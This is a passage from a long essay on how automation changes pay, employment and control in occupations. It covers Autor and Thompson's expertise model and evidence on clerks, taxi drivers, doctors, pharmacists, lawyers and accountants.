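Training also changes who counts as an entrant. The young women who never became operators had invested nothing in the job, and could apply for secretarial or restaurant work instead. A 17-year-old who hasn't chosen a career is in much the same position today. But a student in the last year of medical school already has the debt and specialised skills of a practising doctor, without the savings or patients. In law and medicine, then, those who have nearly finished training may be the most exposed to a sudden decline. Neither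 the operators' records nor the Swedish ones include a group quite like them.

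## Task records: which tasks were automated and what happened to pay

People who start out in a declining occupation lose earnings on average, but pay in the occupation can still rise. In 1980, American accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work, such as reconciling bank statements or compiling lists of stock. Computers took over much of it over the following decades. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares what then happened to the two occupations. Pay in the table is hourly and adjusted for inflation.

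| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Change | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, including bookkeepers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks earned 9% more than accounting clerks in 1980 and about a third less in 2018. In a lecture with the same title as the paper, Autor and Thompson (2026) said that employment in other occupations grew 49% over those years and pay grew 20%. Relative to other workers' pay, accounting clerks' pay therefore rose about 16% and inventory clerks' fell about 28%.

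In the older view of automation, which the MIT economist David Autor helped to develop, employers need less of an occupation's labour when machines take over some of its tasks, so its pay and employment fall together. Lower costs may bring in enough new business to offset the fall, but two occupations that lose similar tasks should still fare similarly, so this view does not easily explain the pair above. It also does not easily explain why pay did not consistently fall in occupations with a lot of routine work, which shrank across the rich countries for four decades. Autor and Neil Thompson, also at MIT, think the older view leaves out whether the machines took the expert tasks or the inexpert ones.

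### How the model works

In their model, each skilled task requires a level of expertise between 0 and 1, and only workers at or above that level can do it. Workers are spread evenly along the same scale, so the top fifth can do a task at level 0.8 and the top 60% can do one at 0.4. Anyone can do generic tasks, such as greeting customers.

Each worker in an occupation has to do all of its tasks that machines don't do. Autor and Thompson give the example of travel expenses. Professionals file their own claims, although this takes little skill, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. This is the strong bundle of Garicano, Li and Wu's model, and it means that the hardest task left to people decides who can enter. If *I* is the level that machines have reached, a worker with expertise *e* can do a job whose hardest task is at level φ only if

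φ ≤ max(*e*, *I*)

So either the worker or the machine must be able to do the hardest task.

In the model, as *I* rises but stays below φ, machines take over the easier skilled tasks, and workers produce more because they have more time for the rest. The hardest task still keeps most people out of the job, so pay rises. Once *I* reaches φ, machines can do the hardest task too, and only generic tasks remain. Anyone can then do the job, so newcomers arrive and pay drops at once to the level of every other inexpert job.

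In Gans's model, pay also falls when machines take over the hardest task, but it stays roughly the same when they take over easier ones. Autor and Thompson predict that pay rises when easier tasks are automated, because in their model the price of the remaining expertise can go up as workers become more productive.

### A job with four tasks

A hypothetical claims clerk at an insurance company spends two hours a day on each of four tasks: answering the telephone (level 0), filing forms (0.2), checking payments (0.4) and settling disputed claims (0.8). Each claim needs the same amount of all four. The table shows what happens if software takes over either the filing or the disputes.

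| | Before | Software files the forms | Software settles the disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest task left | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average expertise of the tasks left | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Share of workers able to do the job | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Claims per clerk | 100 | 133 | 133 |
| Autor and Thompson: pay | | Rises | Falls |
| Autor and Thompson: employment, relative to other jobs | | Falls | Rises |
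| Older view: pay and employment | | Both fall | Both fall |

Either way, the job loses a quarter of its tasks, and the clerk handles a third more claims because eight hours are now split among three tasks instead of four. The older view is based only on the share of tasks lost, so its prediction is the same in both cases.

Autor and Thompson usually explain the first case by saying that fewer people qualify once the easy tasks are automated. Their formal model does not quite imply this, because the number of people in such a job stays constant and falls only relative to the jobs that newcomers have entered. In the table, 20% of workers can do the job both before and after the software arrives, because settling disputes was always part of it. The model does not by itself predict that half a million accounting clerks' jobs would disappear.

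Real offices are less strict than the model about who does what. If the insurer had let some clerks file all day and never given them a disputed claim, those clerks could not do the job that remains, and the pool of qualified people would shrink. Autor and Thompson's data come closer to this looser version, because they measure the average expertise of an occupation's tasks, whereas the model depends on the hardest task. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that they use the average instead.

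The model also assumes that customers buy a lot more when a service becomes cheaper. If the insurer has no more claims than before, it needs 25% fewer clerks whichever task the software automates. Autor and Thompson accept limited demand as a plausible alternative explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks, who may have become productive enough to meet all the demand for bookkeeping.

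### Scoring expertise by the rarity of words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson scored the expertise of thousands of tasks using the words in official job descriptions instead of their own opinions. Experts develop specialised words to save time when discussing things they meet often and other people rarely do. An economist can say "elasticity" to a colleague, but needs a whole phrase to explain it to a stranger. The US government writes its job descriptions for job seekers and careers advisers, so a rare word in one, such as "conduit" in an electrician's tasks, probably means plain words would not have been enough.

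The score of a word is

expertise = 100 − 10 × (log₁₀ *U* + 4)

where *U* is roughly how often the word appears in a million words of American school and college reading. Autor and Thompson took *U* from a 1995 guide for teachers, which lowers it for words that appear in only a few subjects. "Luminance" appears about 0.1 times per million words, so it scores about 70, while "color" scores 39. Ten extra points mean that a word is ten times as rare. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it turns up in writing about law, medicine and much else, so it counts as less expert than an equally rare word from a single field.

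A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks. Autor and Thompson rescaled the scores so that the average worker's occupation in 1980 scored zero and one unit was one standard deviation, a measure of how widely occupations' scores vary. Bank tellers scored −0.66, averaged over 1980 and 2018, and electricians scored 0.91.

Occupations with higher scores pay more, as they should if the scores measure something scarce. An occupation that scored one unit higher paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018. *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson's essay for general readers, reports that a gap of 16% to 31% remains after controlling for education and type of occupation, but the estimates in their paper range from about 7% to 14% with those controls.

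The evidence is weaker within occupations. The 2026 lecture reports a test on 1,295 people who described their duties in a 2008 survey. Those who used rarer words earned more, but the link shrank by about three-quarters when Autor and Thompson compared people in the same occupation with similar education and experience. The remaining link was only marginally significant.

Rare words can also be a misleading sign of expertise. Singing "a cappella or with musical accompaniment" scores 11.25, while monitoring the movements of aircraft scores 4.15, and dental assistants score higher than computer scientists. Old-fashioned words score high even when the work was simple, which Autor and Thompson partly correct for with a list of 3,000 words that American nine-year-olds know. Scores that are too low are harder to correct. Descriptions of managers' work consist of vague phrases such as "prepare plans",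 so they score low, and among managers a higher score goes with slightly lower pay. A lawyer's decision about whether a client should settle could also score too low, because plain words can describe difficult judgements.

### Which tasks came and went

The task descriptions come from two government lists, the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and its online successor, O*NET, in 2018. The lists describe the same work in different words, so Autor and Thompson used an OpenAI model to turn each description into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then measured the distance between every old task and every new one. They chose the cut-off for a match after checking 600 proposed pairs by hand. They counted old tasks with no close match in 2018 as removed, and new tasks with no close match in 1977 as added.

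The change in an occupation's expertise is then

Δ*X* = *r* × (*X*₇₇ − *X*ᵣ) + *a* × (*X*ₐ − *X*₁₈)

Here *r* is the share of the 1977 tasks that disappeared and *a* is the share of the 2018 tasks that are new. *X*₇₇ and *X*₁₈ are the occupation's average expertise in each year, and *X*ᵣ and *X*ₐ are the averages for the removed and added tasks. Filing clerks lost 13.2% of their tasks, which scored −1.55 on average, compared with 0.22 for the whole job. Removing them raised the job's expertise by 0.132 × 1.77, or 0.23. New tasks made up 5.3% of the 2018 list and scored −4.79 on average, compared with 0.51 for the whole job, so adding them lowered its expertise by 0.28. Together, the two changes made the job slightly less expert.

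This example also shows why the scores are a poor guide to any single occupation. One of the removed tasks was entering data on punched cards, and the new work was entering data into a computer, which many people would call the same task on a different machine. The method counts a removal and an addition, and the clerks appear to lose expertise because "input data" is a plainer phrase than anything involving a keypunch. Errors like this should partly cancel out across hundreds of occupations.

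### Results for 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson matched these changes to census figures on pay and employment in 303 occupations, which cover almost the whole American workforce, in 1980 and 2018. They estimated

Δln *w* = α + β₁Δ*X* + β₂Δ*T* + γ + ε

where Δln *w* is the growth in an occupation's hourly pay per decade, Δ*T* is the share of tasks added minus the share removed, γ allows for differences between 12 broad groups of occupations, and ε is the error term. They ran the same calculation with employment in place of pay. The table gives the estimates per decade, with standard errors in brackets.

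| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 units | +1.8% (0.5) | −5.1% (2.0) |
| Tasks added exceed tasks removed by 10% | +3.3% (1.2) | +14.3% (5.2) |

As the model predicts, pay rose and employment fell, compared with other occupations, where expertise rose, and the reverse happened where expertise fell. Occupations that gained tasks gained both pay and workers, as the older view predicts. The two views are compatible because a change in the number of tasks alters how much of an occupation's labour employers want, while a change in expertise alters how many people can supply it.

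The results are less clear when lost tasks are separated from new ones. Losing expert tasks lowered pay and losing inexpert ones raised it, but the number of tasks lost had no statistically clear effect on pay. Almost all the evidence on employment comes from lost tasks. The estimates for new tasks point in the expected direction but are too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

The effects are modest. An occupation whose expertise rose by 0.1 units a decade from 1980 to 2018 would have had pay about 7% higher and employment about 18% lower by the end than otherwise. That is an unusually large rise, as the average across all workers was less than 0.01 units a decade. Within the broad groups, changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth. Accounting and inventory clerks are good examples of the mechanism, but pay in most occupations depended mainly on other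 things.

### Did automation cause these changes?

These findings are correlations. An occupation's pay might rise for some other reason, and employers might then redesign the job around its harder tasks. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which computers were likely to take over wherever they occurred. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classify every task, and agreed with it on 89 of the 100 they checked. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in 1977 and two-thirds of those that had disappeared by 2018.

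Researchers calculated how much each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. They used only 1977 job descriptions, so changes in pay after 1980 could not have affected the result. Predicted expertise rose in occupations where the routine tasks were the easy part of the job and fell where they were the hard part. Pay moved in the predicted direction in both cases. Each additional unit of predicted gain in expertise went with about 5% higher pay growth per decade.

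The result for employment is much less certain. With all the available occupations, the predicted gain had no detectable effect on the number of workers (an estimate of −1.6%, with a standard error of 4.0). The effect became large and significant, at about −15% per decade, only after Autor and Thompson dropped telephone operators and three other occupations that had shrunk dramatically. They dropped them because the model assumes every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do, and these kept hardly any. Typists and bank tellers were already missing because all their 1977 tasks counted as routine, which left no tasks to score.

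This test therefore leaves out several of the best-known white-collar declines. Leaving them out is defensible in a test of the model, but it limits what a forecaster can learn from the result. Pay may rise as the number of workers falls in occupations where people keep a substantial part of the work. Where machines can do nearly everything, or customers stop using the service, an occupation can shrink without the remaining workers becoming more valuable.

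Even the result for pay does not come from an experiment. Occupations in which routine work was the hard part may have differed in other ways that lowered pay, such as facing more competition from imports. Controlling for 12 broad groups removes some of these differences, but probably not all.

### Taxi drivers and navigation software

Thompson's favourite example of lost expertise is the taxi driver. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, he says that drivers' knowledge of local streets set them apart until satellite navigation automated it. He says the result was "lower wages, but many more drivers". The lecture contrasts them with proofreaders, who lost mostly inexpert tasks, such as laying the proof and the original side by side. The table shows the change since 1980 in each group.

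| | Employment by 2000 | Employment by 2018 | Pay by 2000 | Pay by 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | +40% | +249% | +12% | +16% |
| Proofreaders | −17% | −60% | +22% | +44% |
| Other occupations | +42% | +49% | +13% | +20% |

The number of drivers grew at the same pace as other employment until 2000, then rose two and a half times by 2018, which fits the arrival of cheap navigation devices. Drivers' pay still grew by about 4% after 2000, compared with about 6% in other occupations. The relative loss of 2% or 3% is small for such a large influx of newcomers.

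Navigation software was only one of the changes. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) studied Uber's spread across American cities between 2009 and 2015 in *Drivers of Disruption*. According to a summary by the Oxford Martin School (2017), the number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50% on average after Uber arrived, and salaried drivers' pay fell by about 10% compared with cities that Uber had not reached. Uber's app found the passengers, set the fare and let people use their own cars, often without a taxi licence. Uber probably could not have relied on so many inexperienced drivers without navigation software. The census figures for 2000 and 2018 cannot separate the effects of the two technologies.

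### Pay rises that nobody received

The average pay of an occupation can rise even if no one in it gets a raise. If an office has one clerk earning $12 an hour and another earning $20, and the lower-paid clerk leaves and is not replaced, average pay rises 25%, from $16 to $20. Some of the 39% rise in accounting clerks' pay may have come about in this way. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who does a job from changes in what the same people are paid. They found signs of both, but their data were not precise enough to show how much each contributed.

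The difference matters to anyone already in the job. In Sweden, the lowest-paid third of workers in declining occupations lost far more than the rest, and average pay among the people who remain would not include their losses. The difference also weakens the best argument for the model. Rising pay for accounting clerks seems to show that qualified people became scarce, because a fall in demand alone would be expected to lower pay. But average pay would also rise, without any new scarcity, if employers responded to falling demand by letting the least skilled clerks go. The case of inventory clerks has a similar problem. Online shopping increased demand for warehouse work, which explains some of the growth in jobs but not the fall in pay. A larger supply of workers, or a less skilled group of them, would explain the fall.

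### Licences and the speed of entry

In the model, pay falls when machines take over a job's expert tasks because more people enter the occupation. This assumes that anyone able to do the remaining tasks is allowed to do them. Many cities used to limit the number of taxis, so a person who could find every street with a navigation device still needed permission to carry passengers. Drivers entered in large numbers once ride-hailing companies found a way around the rules.

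Automating the expert tasks could have quite different results if a law reserves the work for licensed people and stays in force. The licence holders would do the work faster, nobody without a licence could undercut them, and they might keep much of the gain. Autor and Thompson think that AI able to diagnose complex conditions could lower doctors' pay and expand what nurse practitioners are allowed to do, but that "medical guilds will surely try to block their path". Their estimates don't separate out the effect of licences, so they can't show how much protection a licence gives. The consequences for lawyers, doctors and accountants depend partly on how the law reserves each task.

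The model also doesn't predict how long pay takes to change. It compares one state of technology with another and assumes that workers have already moved to the best job they can get. Newcomers can learn to drive a taxi with a navigation device in days. Where the remaining tasks still take years of training, pay could stay high for some time after the hardest task is automated, then fall as the first larger classes of trainees finish.

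### Deskilled clerks and specialised clerks

What happened to inventory clerks comes close to what Braverman and the proletarianization theorists described. Stock-control systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, so the knowledge of what was in the warehouse passed to the company's system and people were left to count and stack. *Beyond Job Displacement* quotes an undercover worker at Amazon who said in 2013 that "we are machines, we are robots". Medical schools were training more doctors, and McKinlay and Stoeckle expected the resulting surplus to push down pay and weaken the profession. Inventory clerks also faced a surplus, but theirs came from the job becoming easier to enter.

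The taxi driver's loss is closer to Haug's idea of deprofessionalization. She expected experts' knowledge to matter less once it was stored in computers, and anyone with a phone can now get directions across an unfamiliar city. Taxi drivers were never a profession in the full sense, but passengers relied on their scarce knowledge, which became widely available within about a decade.

The accounting clerks who stayed, by contrast, did more problem-solving and earned more for it. By Autor and Thompson's measure, the expertise of clerical work rose by 0.03 units a decade, faster than in any of the other 11 broad groups, although Braverman had used clerks as a main example of workers whose jobs were losing skill. Freidson's picture of a profession dividing into ranks fits better than Braverman's. But Freidson expected the lower rank to remain and follow rules written by the upper one, and many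 of the less expert accounting jobs disappeared.

Automation's effect on an occupation can also reverse. Autor and Thompson point out that Amazon's stock systems first made warehouse jobs simpler and more numerous, but that its robots may now make them more technical, better paid and scarcer.

A single tool can also have both effects on people with the same job title, because a task that is expert for one worker may be routine for another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but the main skill of an editorial assistant. In Autor and Thompson's example of software engineers, writing basic code is a supporting task for senior engineers, so AI that does it should make their design work more valuable. It is the most expert task junior engineers do, so the same AI should lower their starting pay, although more people may be able to enter the occupation. But junior engineers become senior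 ones partly by writing that code, and firms can't all rely on others to train them. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, residencies and similar schemes to provide the training eventually, if experienced workers are valuable enough for someone to pay for it.

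## Doctors, lawyers and accountants since the 1970s: were the two theories right?

The numbers of American doctors, lawyers and accountants all grew between the 1970s and 2022, when generative AI reached the general public. Neither theory predicted otherwise, so they have to be tested on what happened to professionals' employment, pay, control of their work and standing with clients. About fifty years of records cover these outcomes, but they are much better for doctors than for lawyers or accountants.

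### Doctors: from owners to employees

The number of American doctors roughly tripled between 1970 and 2020, while the population grew by about 60%. A much smaller share of doctors now own their practices. *Updated Data on Physician Practice Arrangements* (Kane, 2015) compared American Medical Association (AMA) surveys and found that the share fell from 76.1% in 1983 to 50.8% in 2014. Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors continue to shift away from private practice* puts it at 35.4% in the newest survey, from 2024. The table also uses figures from *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before* (Garvey, 2025), an AMA news report on the 2024 survey.

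| Share of doctors who | 1983 | 2012 | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own all or part of their practice | 76.1% | 53.2% | 50.8% | 35.4% |
| Work in a practice of ten doctors or fewer | 79.6% | 61.4% | 60.7% | 47.4% |
| Work in a practice that doctors wholly own | Not asked | 60.1% | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| Work for a hospital or a practice it owns, at least in part | Not asked | 29.0% | 32.8% | 46.7% |

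The share of doctors who own their practices fell by 1.2% a year from 1983 to 2012 and by 3.4% a year from 2012 to 2024. The later decline was about as fast as the decline in data-entry clerks, but these doctors stayed in their occupation and changed only their position in it.

The direction of physicians' shift from self-employment to employment was easier to predict than its timing. AMA's *Employed physicians outnumber self-employed* reports that the self-employed share of physicians fell by 14 percentage points between 1988 and 1994. At that rate, employed physicians would soon have outnumbered the self-employed, but they did not until 2018. According to Repertoire's *Younger physicians and women physicians are more likely to be employed*, the AMA acknowledged that this took much longer than anyone had expected.

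Much of the change came through new doctors. Young doctors have always been more likely than older ones to be employees, so it is fairer to compare doctors of the same age in different years. The share of male doctors under 40 who were employees or contractors rose from 30% in 1983 to 63% in 2014. For women under 40 it rose from 52% to 69%. The AMA found that the self-employed share of doctors under 45 also fell, from 44.3% in 2012 to 31.7% in 2022. Older owners could mostly keep their practices until they retired, although some sold them to hospitals.

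When the AMA asked doctors why their practices had been sold, 70.8% said the need to negotiate higher payments from insurers was important. Access to costly resources came second, at 64.9%, and coping with insurers' rules third, at 63.6%. The proletarianization theorists seem to have been right about the importance of expensive equipment, but insurers' bargaining power mattered at least as much. The AMA also blames Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, whose payments to doctors fell by 33% between 2001 and 2025 after adjusting for practice costs. The AMA lobbies for higher payments, so it has a reason to stress this cause.

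The prediction about pay was much less accurate. McKinlay and Stoeckle cited a projection that doctors' incomes would fall by 30% in about a decade. Their average income in 1986 was $119,500, or about $258,000 in 2015 dollars, so a 30% fall would have taken it to about $181,000. *Earnings of Employed and Self-employed US Health Care Professionals, 2001 to 2015* (Nasseh and Vujicic, 2018) puts the median for 2001–05 at $223,805 for self-employed doctors and $179,350 for employed ones, also in 2015 dollars. The average in such a highly paid group is usually well above the median, so a 30% fall almost certainly did not happen, though a small one may have.

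Both medians then rose about 12% by 2011–15, while the self-employed share in these census data fell from 35% to 25%. After adjusting for age, sex, race and state, Nasseh and Vujicic found that self-employed doctors earned $19,679 more than employed ones in the first period and $10,623 less in the second. Their data did not record specialties, so differences in specialty could explain part of the reversal. Among dentists, most of whom still work for themselves, median pay for the self-employed fell 16%, while employed dentists' pay barely changed. In both professions, employees did better relative to owners than the proletarianization thesis would suggest.

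Doctors' control over their work fell more than their pay did. In 1988 Haug pointed to Medicare's rules on how long a hospital stay it would pay for, and to the review bodies that judged whether patients needed to be in hospital. Calnan (2026) notes in *Physicians and Professionalism* that managers now schedule doctors' hours, which doctors used to set themselves. In the AMA's *Physician Practice Benchmark Survey*, 70.5% of doctors received at least some of their pay as salary in 2024, and 55.0% received some based on their productivity.

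These figures also weaken Freidson's reply that doctors take orders only from other doctors. His claim reasonably described many workplaces in 2012, when most doctors still worked in practices wholly owned by doctors. By 2024, 57.8% worked in practices with at least one outside owner. Ownership is an imperfect guide to who gives the orders, though, because hospitals often appoint doctors as medical directors.

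### Nurse practitioners

Nurse practitioners, who have postgraduate training and can diagnose and treat patients, have taken over some of doctors' work. By 2006 they could prescribe in every state, compared with about 21 states in the late 1980s, and by 2022 about half the states let them practise without a doctor's supervision. The number of nurse practitioners more than doubled in the decade to 2022.

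If nurses were displacing doctors, doctors' pay should have suffered most where nurses had the widest powers. *Physician Wages in States with Expanded APRN Scope of Practice* compares doctors' hourly earnings in 2009 in states that gave advanced practice nurses full powers with those in states that restricted them. Family doctors and general practitioners earned $79.36 in the full-powers states and $81.15 in the restricted ones, while paediatricians earned $83.94 and $78.43 respectively. The study treats the differences as statistically insignificant because the averages lay within one standard deviation of each other, but this test cannot rule out a gap of several per cent.

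Surgeons provide a better check, because nurses hardly compete with them. Over ten years, family doctors' pay grew by 5.73% a year in states that gave nurses full powers and 5.11% in restrictive states. Surgeons' pay grew by 6.39% and 5.61%, a slightly bigger difference, so whatever helped doctors in the full-powers states probably had little to do with nurses. There is no sign of a large loss for doctors, at least up to 2009, when there were far fewer nurse practitioners than there are now.

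### Haug's test at her own date

By 2009, the year Haug had proposed for a new test, the internet had done much of what she expected computers to do. A Pew Research Center survey that year found that 57% of American adults used the internet when they needed help with a health problem. But it had not replaced doctors for most people, since 86% still asked a health professional, and 68% asked a friend or relative.

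Americans seem to have lost faith in medicine as an institution much more than in the doctors who treat them. In polls that Robert Blendon and colleagues at Harvard compared in 2014, the share with great confidence in the leaders of medicine fell from 73% in 1966 to 34% in 2012, but about seven in ten still rated doctors' honesty and ethics highly.

Sociologists had also changed their view. A review by Stefan Timmermans and Hyeyoung Oh describes the medical profession as one of several stakeholders competing for market share and power, according to its abstract, reposted on the blog timallenmdjd (2010). This is far from the professional dominance Freidson described, but a profession that still has power has not been deprofessionalized.

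Haug's test required both the public and sociologists to see medicine as deprofessionalized, and in 2009 neither clearly did, so her hypothesis failed on its own terms. Still, all three of her measures had declined to some extent. Doctors had lost a good deal of autonomy and somewhat less authority over patients, while their monopoly of knowledge had weakened mainly in the sense that patients could look things up. Insurers and employers had caused most of the loss of autonomy. Computers, which Haug thought the greatest threat, had done much less damage by then.

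### Pharmacists: employees with rising pay

Pharmacists moved out of self-employment even more completely than doctors did. According to *A Most Egalitarian Profession* (Goldin and Katz, 2016), about 40% of American pharmacists were self-employed in 1966 and about 5% by 2011. The share working in independent pharmacies fell from over three-quarters in the late 1950s to 14% in 2009, when most of the rest worked in chains, supermarkets and hospitals.

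Full-time pharmacists' median earnings rose relative to those of doctors, lawyers and vets between 1970 and 2010, whereas the proletarianization thesis implies that their pay should have fallen. Among full-time pharmacists, women's earnings also rose from 66% of men's in 1970 to 92% in 2010.

Goldin and Katz attribute the change to three developments. Large chains replaced owner-run shops. Computer records and prescription insurance let any pharmacist see a customer's history, so one could easily take over from another. Drug companies made more of the medicines that pharmacists had once mixed. As a result, customers had less reason to want a particular pharmacist, and part-time work no longer carried much of a penalty. In 1970 owners earned about 17% more than employees who worked the same hours, but the premium later disappeared.

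This is a difficult case for Autor and Thompson's model. Mixing medicines took skill, and if it was the most expert part of the job, pay should have fallen when factories took it over. One possible explanation is that the occupation stayed hard to enter even though the work had become easier, because a new pharmacist still needs a licence and a doctorate that takes about six years. Wider insurance cover probably also increased demand for prescriptions. In Nasseh and Vujicic's figures, employed pharmacists' median pay rose from $106,407 in 2001–05 to $115,000 in 2006–10, but then stayed there.

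### Lawyers: bigger firms and a lower rank

American lawyers controlled their numbers tightly until the middle of the twentieth century. *The Transformation of the American Legal Profession* reports that there were as many people per lawyer in 1951 as in 1900, partly because the bar limited entry. Lawyers' associations also banned advertising and agreed with estate agents and bankers how to divide up the market. These controls later weakened, and the Supreme Court struck down minimum fees in 1975 and the advertising ban in 1977. The number of lawyers rose by 142% between 1975 and the late 1990s, according to *The Professions Are Dead, Long Live the Professions*, a 1999 article. In England and Wales the number of practising solicitors grew by half in about 11 years.

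The sociologist Robert Rothman argued in 1984 that law was deprofessionalizing because clients were learning more, neighbouring occupations were taking over some legal work, and more lawyers were working for large organisations. The 1999 article also describes other people delivering services that only licensed professionals used to provide. Bogus reports in the *Indiana Law Journal* that the share of Americans who rated lawyers' honesty highly fell from 27% in 1985 to 17% in 1994. But the public had never rated lawyers as highly as doctors, and its low opinion did not stop the profession from growing.

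Large law firms grew fastest. In the late 1950s only 38 American firms had more than 50 lawyers, and by 1985 about 500 did. Corporations bought a rising share of legal services, and big firms served them by employing many salaried associates under each partner. This resembles proletarianization, except that the owners who divide up an associate's work are themselves lawyers, because almost every American state bars non-lawyers from owning a law firm. In medicine, a hospital company can buy a practice.

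The result has been a wide gap in pay among lawyers. Since about 2000, the salaries of new law graduates have fallen into two clusters, a high one at the largest firms and a much lower one for most other graduates. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, lawyers' median pay was $90,290 in 2002 and $135,740 in 2022, a fall of about 7% after inflation. The survey excludes partners, whose incomes at the most profitable firms rose a great deal over the same period.

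Robert Brooks's *Cheaper by the Hour* (2011) is about the lowest rank of lawyers. Brooks observed and interviewed temporary lawyers in Washington, DC, who reviewed documents for lawsuits and investigations, marking whether each one was relevant or confidential. Agencies paid them by the hour, and the work did not lead to promotion. Many found it tedious and far below their abilities. Brooks argued that firms had broken legal work into tasks that took less skill and had created an underclass of lawyers to do them.

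These lawyers fit the proletarianization thesis better than any other professionals discussed here. They were fully licensed but had almost no say in what they did. Their later history also suggests that dividing up work can lead to automation. Once firms had separated document review from the rest of a lawyer's job, it was easier to hand it to workers abroad or to software. In 2012 an American federal judge approved the use of software that learns from a lawyer's decisions on a sample of documents and then sorts the rest. By choosing to separate it, firms had made document review the sort of weak bundle that Garicano, Li and Wu describe.

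A study of one group in one city can't show how common such work was. Most lawyers never did it full time, and many temporary lawyers were recent graduates who presumably found better jobs later.

### Accountants: open work and reserved work

The household survey counted about 1.1 million accountants and auditors in 1983 and more than 1.6 million in 2010. The occupation grew somewhat faster than total employment, while the number of accounting clerks fell. Accountants interpreted computers' results, advised clients and dealt with increasingly complicated rules.

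Accountants are also divided by licensing. Fewer than half are certified public accountants (CPAs), who have passed the professional examination and hold a licence. In the United States only a CPA can sign the audit of a public company, but almost anyone can prepare a tax return. In 2014 a court blocked the tax authority's attempt to make paid preparers pass a competence test.

Tax preparation therefore had little legal protection when software arrived in the 1980s. Millions of people began to file their own returns with programs such as TurboTax, but in the late 2010s Americans still paid somebody to prepare more than half of all individual returns. Software also helped the preparers, and it let chains such as H&R Block use seasonal staff with a few weeks' training. Qualified accountants lost simple returns to customers and less qualified preparers who used software, which is very much what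 the Susskinds later predicted for the professions in general.

Firms also sent work abroad. Thomas Friedman's *The World Is Flat* (2005) reports that accountants in India prepared about 25,000 American tax returns in 2003 and 100,000 in 2004, and were expected to prepare 400,000 in 2005. Even 400,000 would have been only about 0.3% of individual returns. The largest accounting firms later built up big offices in India, which took on routine audit and tax work that junior staff in America used to do.

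Auditors kept their reserved work but lost the right to regulate it. Until 2002 the profession's own institute set auditing standards. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board to set the standards for public company audits and inspect audit firms. The law allows only two of the board's five members to be CPAs. This contradicts Freidson more than anything that happened to doctors, because outsiders now judge the technical quality of the work. But the same law required companies to have their financial controls audited, which created a great deal of new business for auditors.

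Accountants' median pay rose from $47,000 in 2002 to $78,000 in 2022, an increase of only 2% or 3% after inflation. Software and offshoring did not cause the sharp fall that simple displacement would predict, but the typical accountant received little of the gain in productivity.

### Surveys of control over work

Researchers have tried to measure control directly by asking professionals about it. Livingstone used five Canadian national surveys between 1982 and 2016 to follow non-managerial professional employees. The table shows the share who could plan or design their own work all or most of the time, and the share who took any part in decisions about the organisation.

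| | 1982 | 2004 | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional employees who plan their own work | 76% | 63% | 68% | 55% |
| Service and industrial workers who plan their own work | 30% | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Professional employees who take part in decisions | 44% | 53% | 48% | 31% |
| Service and industrial workers who take part in decisions | 16% | 40% | 39% | 27% |

By 2016 professional employees and other workers reported similar amounts of control. Professional employees had lost some, as the proletarianization thesis predicts, but other workers had gained some, which Braverman would not have expected. The share of professional employees with more education than their job required also rose from 14% to 27%.

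These figures do not show that any particular profession lost control. The number of Canadian professionals roughly doubled over the period, and many of the newcomers may have worked in occupations that never had much freedom. The surveys do not have separate figures for lawyers, doctors and accountants. They also provide some evidence against the thesis. About 60% of Canadian professionals were employees without managerial roles throughout the period, so professionals as a whole did not become more likely to be employees, even though American doctors did.

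In an early American study, *Proletarianization in Advanced Capitalist Societies*, Wright and Singlemann (1978) tried to separate changes in the mix of jobs from changes in the jobs themselves. Using a 1969 survey of about 1,500 workers, they classed employees as semi-autonomous if they supervised nobody but said their jobs gave them a lot of freedom and let them make a lot of decisions. They calculated the share of such jobs in each combination of occupation and industry, then applied those shares to the 1960 and 1970 censuses.

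The semi-autonomous share rose slightly, from 10.6% to 11.1%. The group had about 230,000 more people than if it had grown only as fast as the workforce. The shift of employment towards industries with more such jobs, including social services, added about 480,000. Changes in the mix of occupations within industries removed about 130,000, and the interaction of the two changes accounted for the rest of the difference. Wright and Singlemann concluded that growth in industries with more semi-autonomous jobs was hiding proletarianization. They expected the growth of social services to slow, and the loss of autonomy to show up in the totals by the end of the century.

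Their method could not detect a loss of freedom within a single occupation, because it assumed that a clerk in a given industry had as much freedom in 1960 as in 1970. They acknowledged that this made proletarianization harder to find. But when Wright and Bill Martin added the 1980 census in a 1987 paper, they found that the working class had shrunk during the 1970s, contrary to the forecast.

### Which parts held, and whether Freidson did better

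The table scores four predictions about professionals. The first three come mainly from the proletarianization thesis. The fourth, that other people or computers would take over some tasks, comes from both theories.

| Prediction | Doctors | Pharmacists | Lawyers | Accountants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More become employees | Yes | Yes, nearly all | Partly, but in firms that lawyers own | Most already were |
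| Employees' pay falls | No | No | Slightly, since 2002 | No |
| Outsiders gain control of the work | Yes, insurers and hospitals | Yes, retail chains | Little | Yes, a federal board for audits |
| Others take over tasks | Some, by nurse practitioners | Some, by drug companies | Some, by temporary staff and software | Yes, by software, customers and staff abroad |

The proletarianization thesis was right about employment and control in medicine but wrong about pay. Most doctors gave up ownership of their practices but kept a high income, whereas the median salaried lawyer lost some income in firms that lawyers still owned. A forecaster should therefore not assume that employment, control and pay move together.

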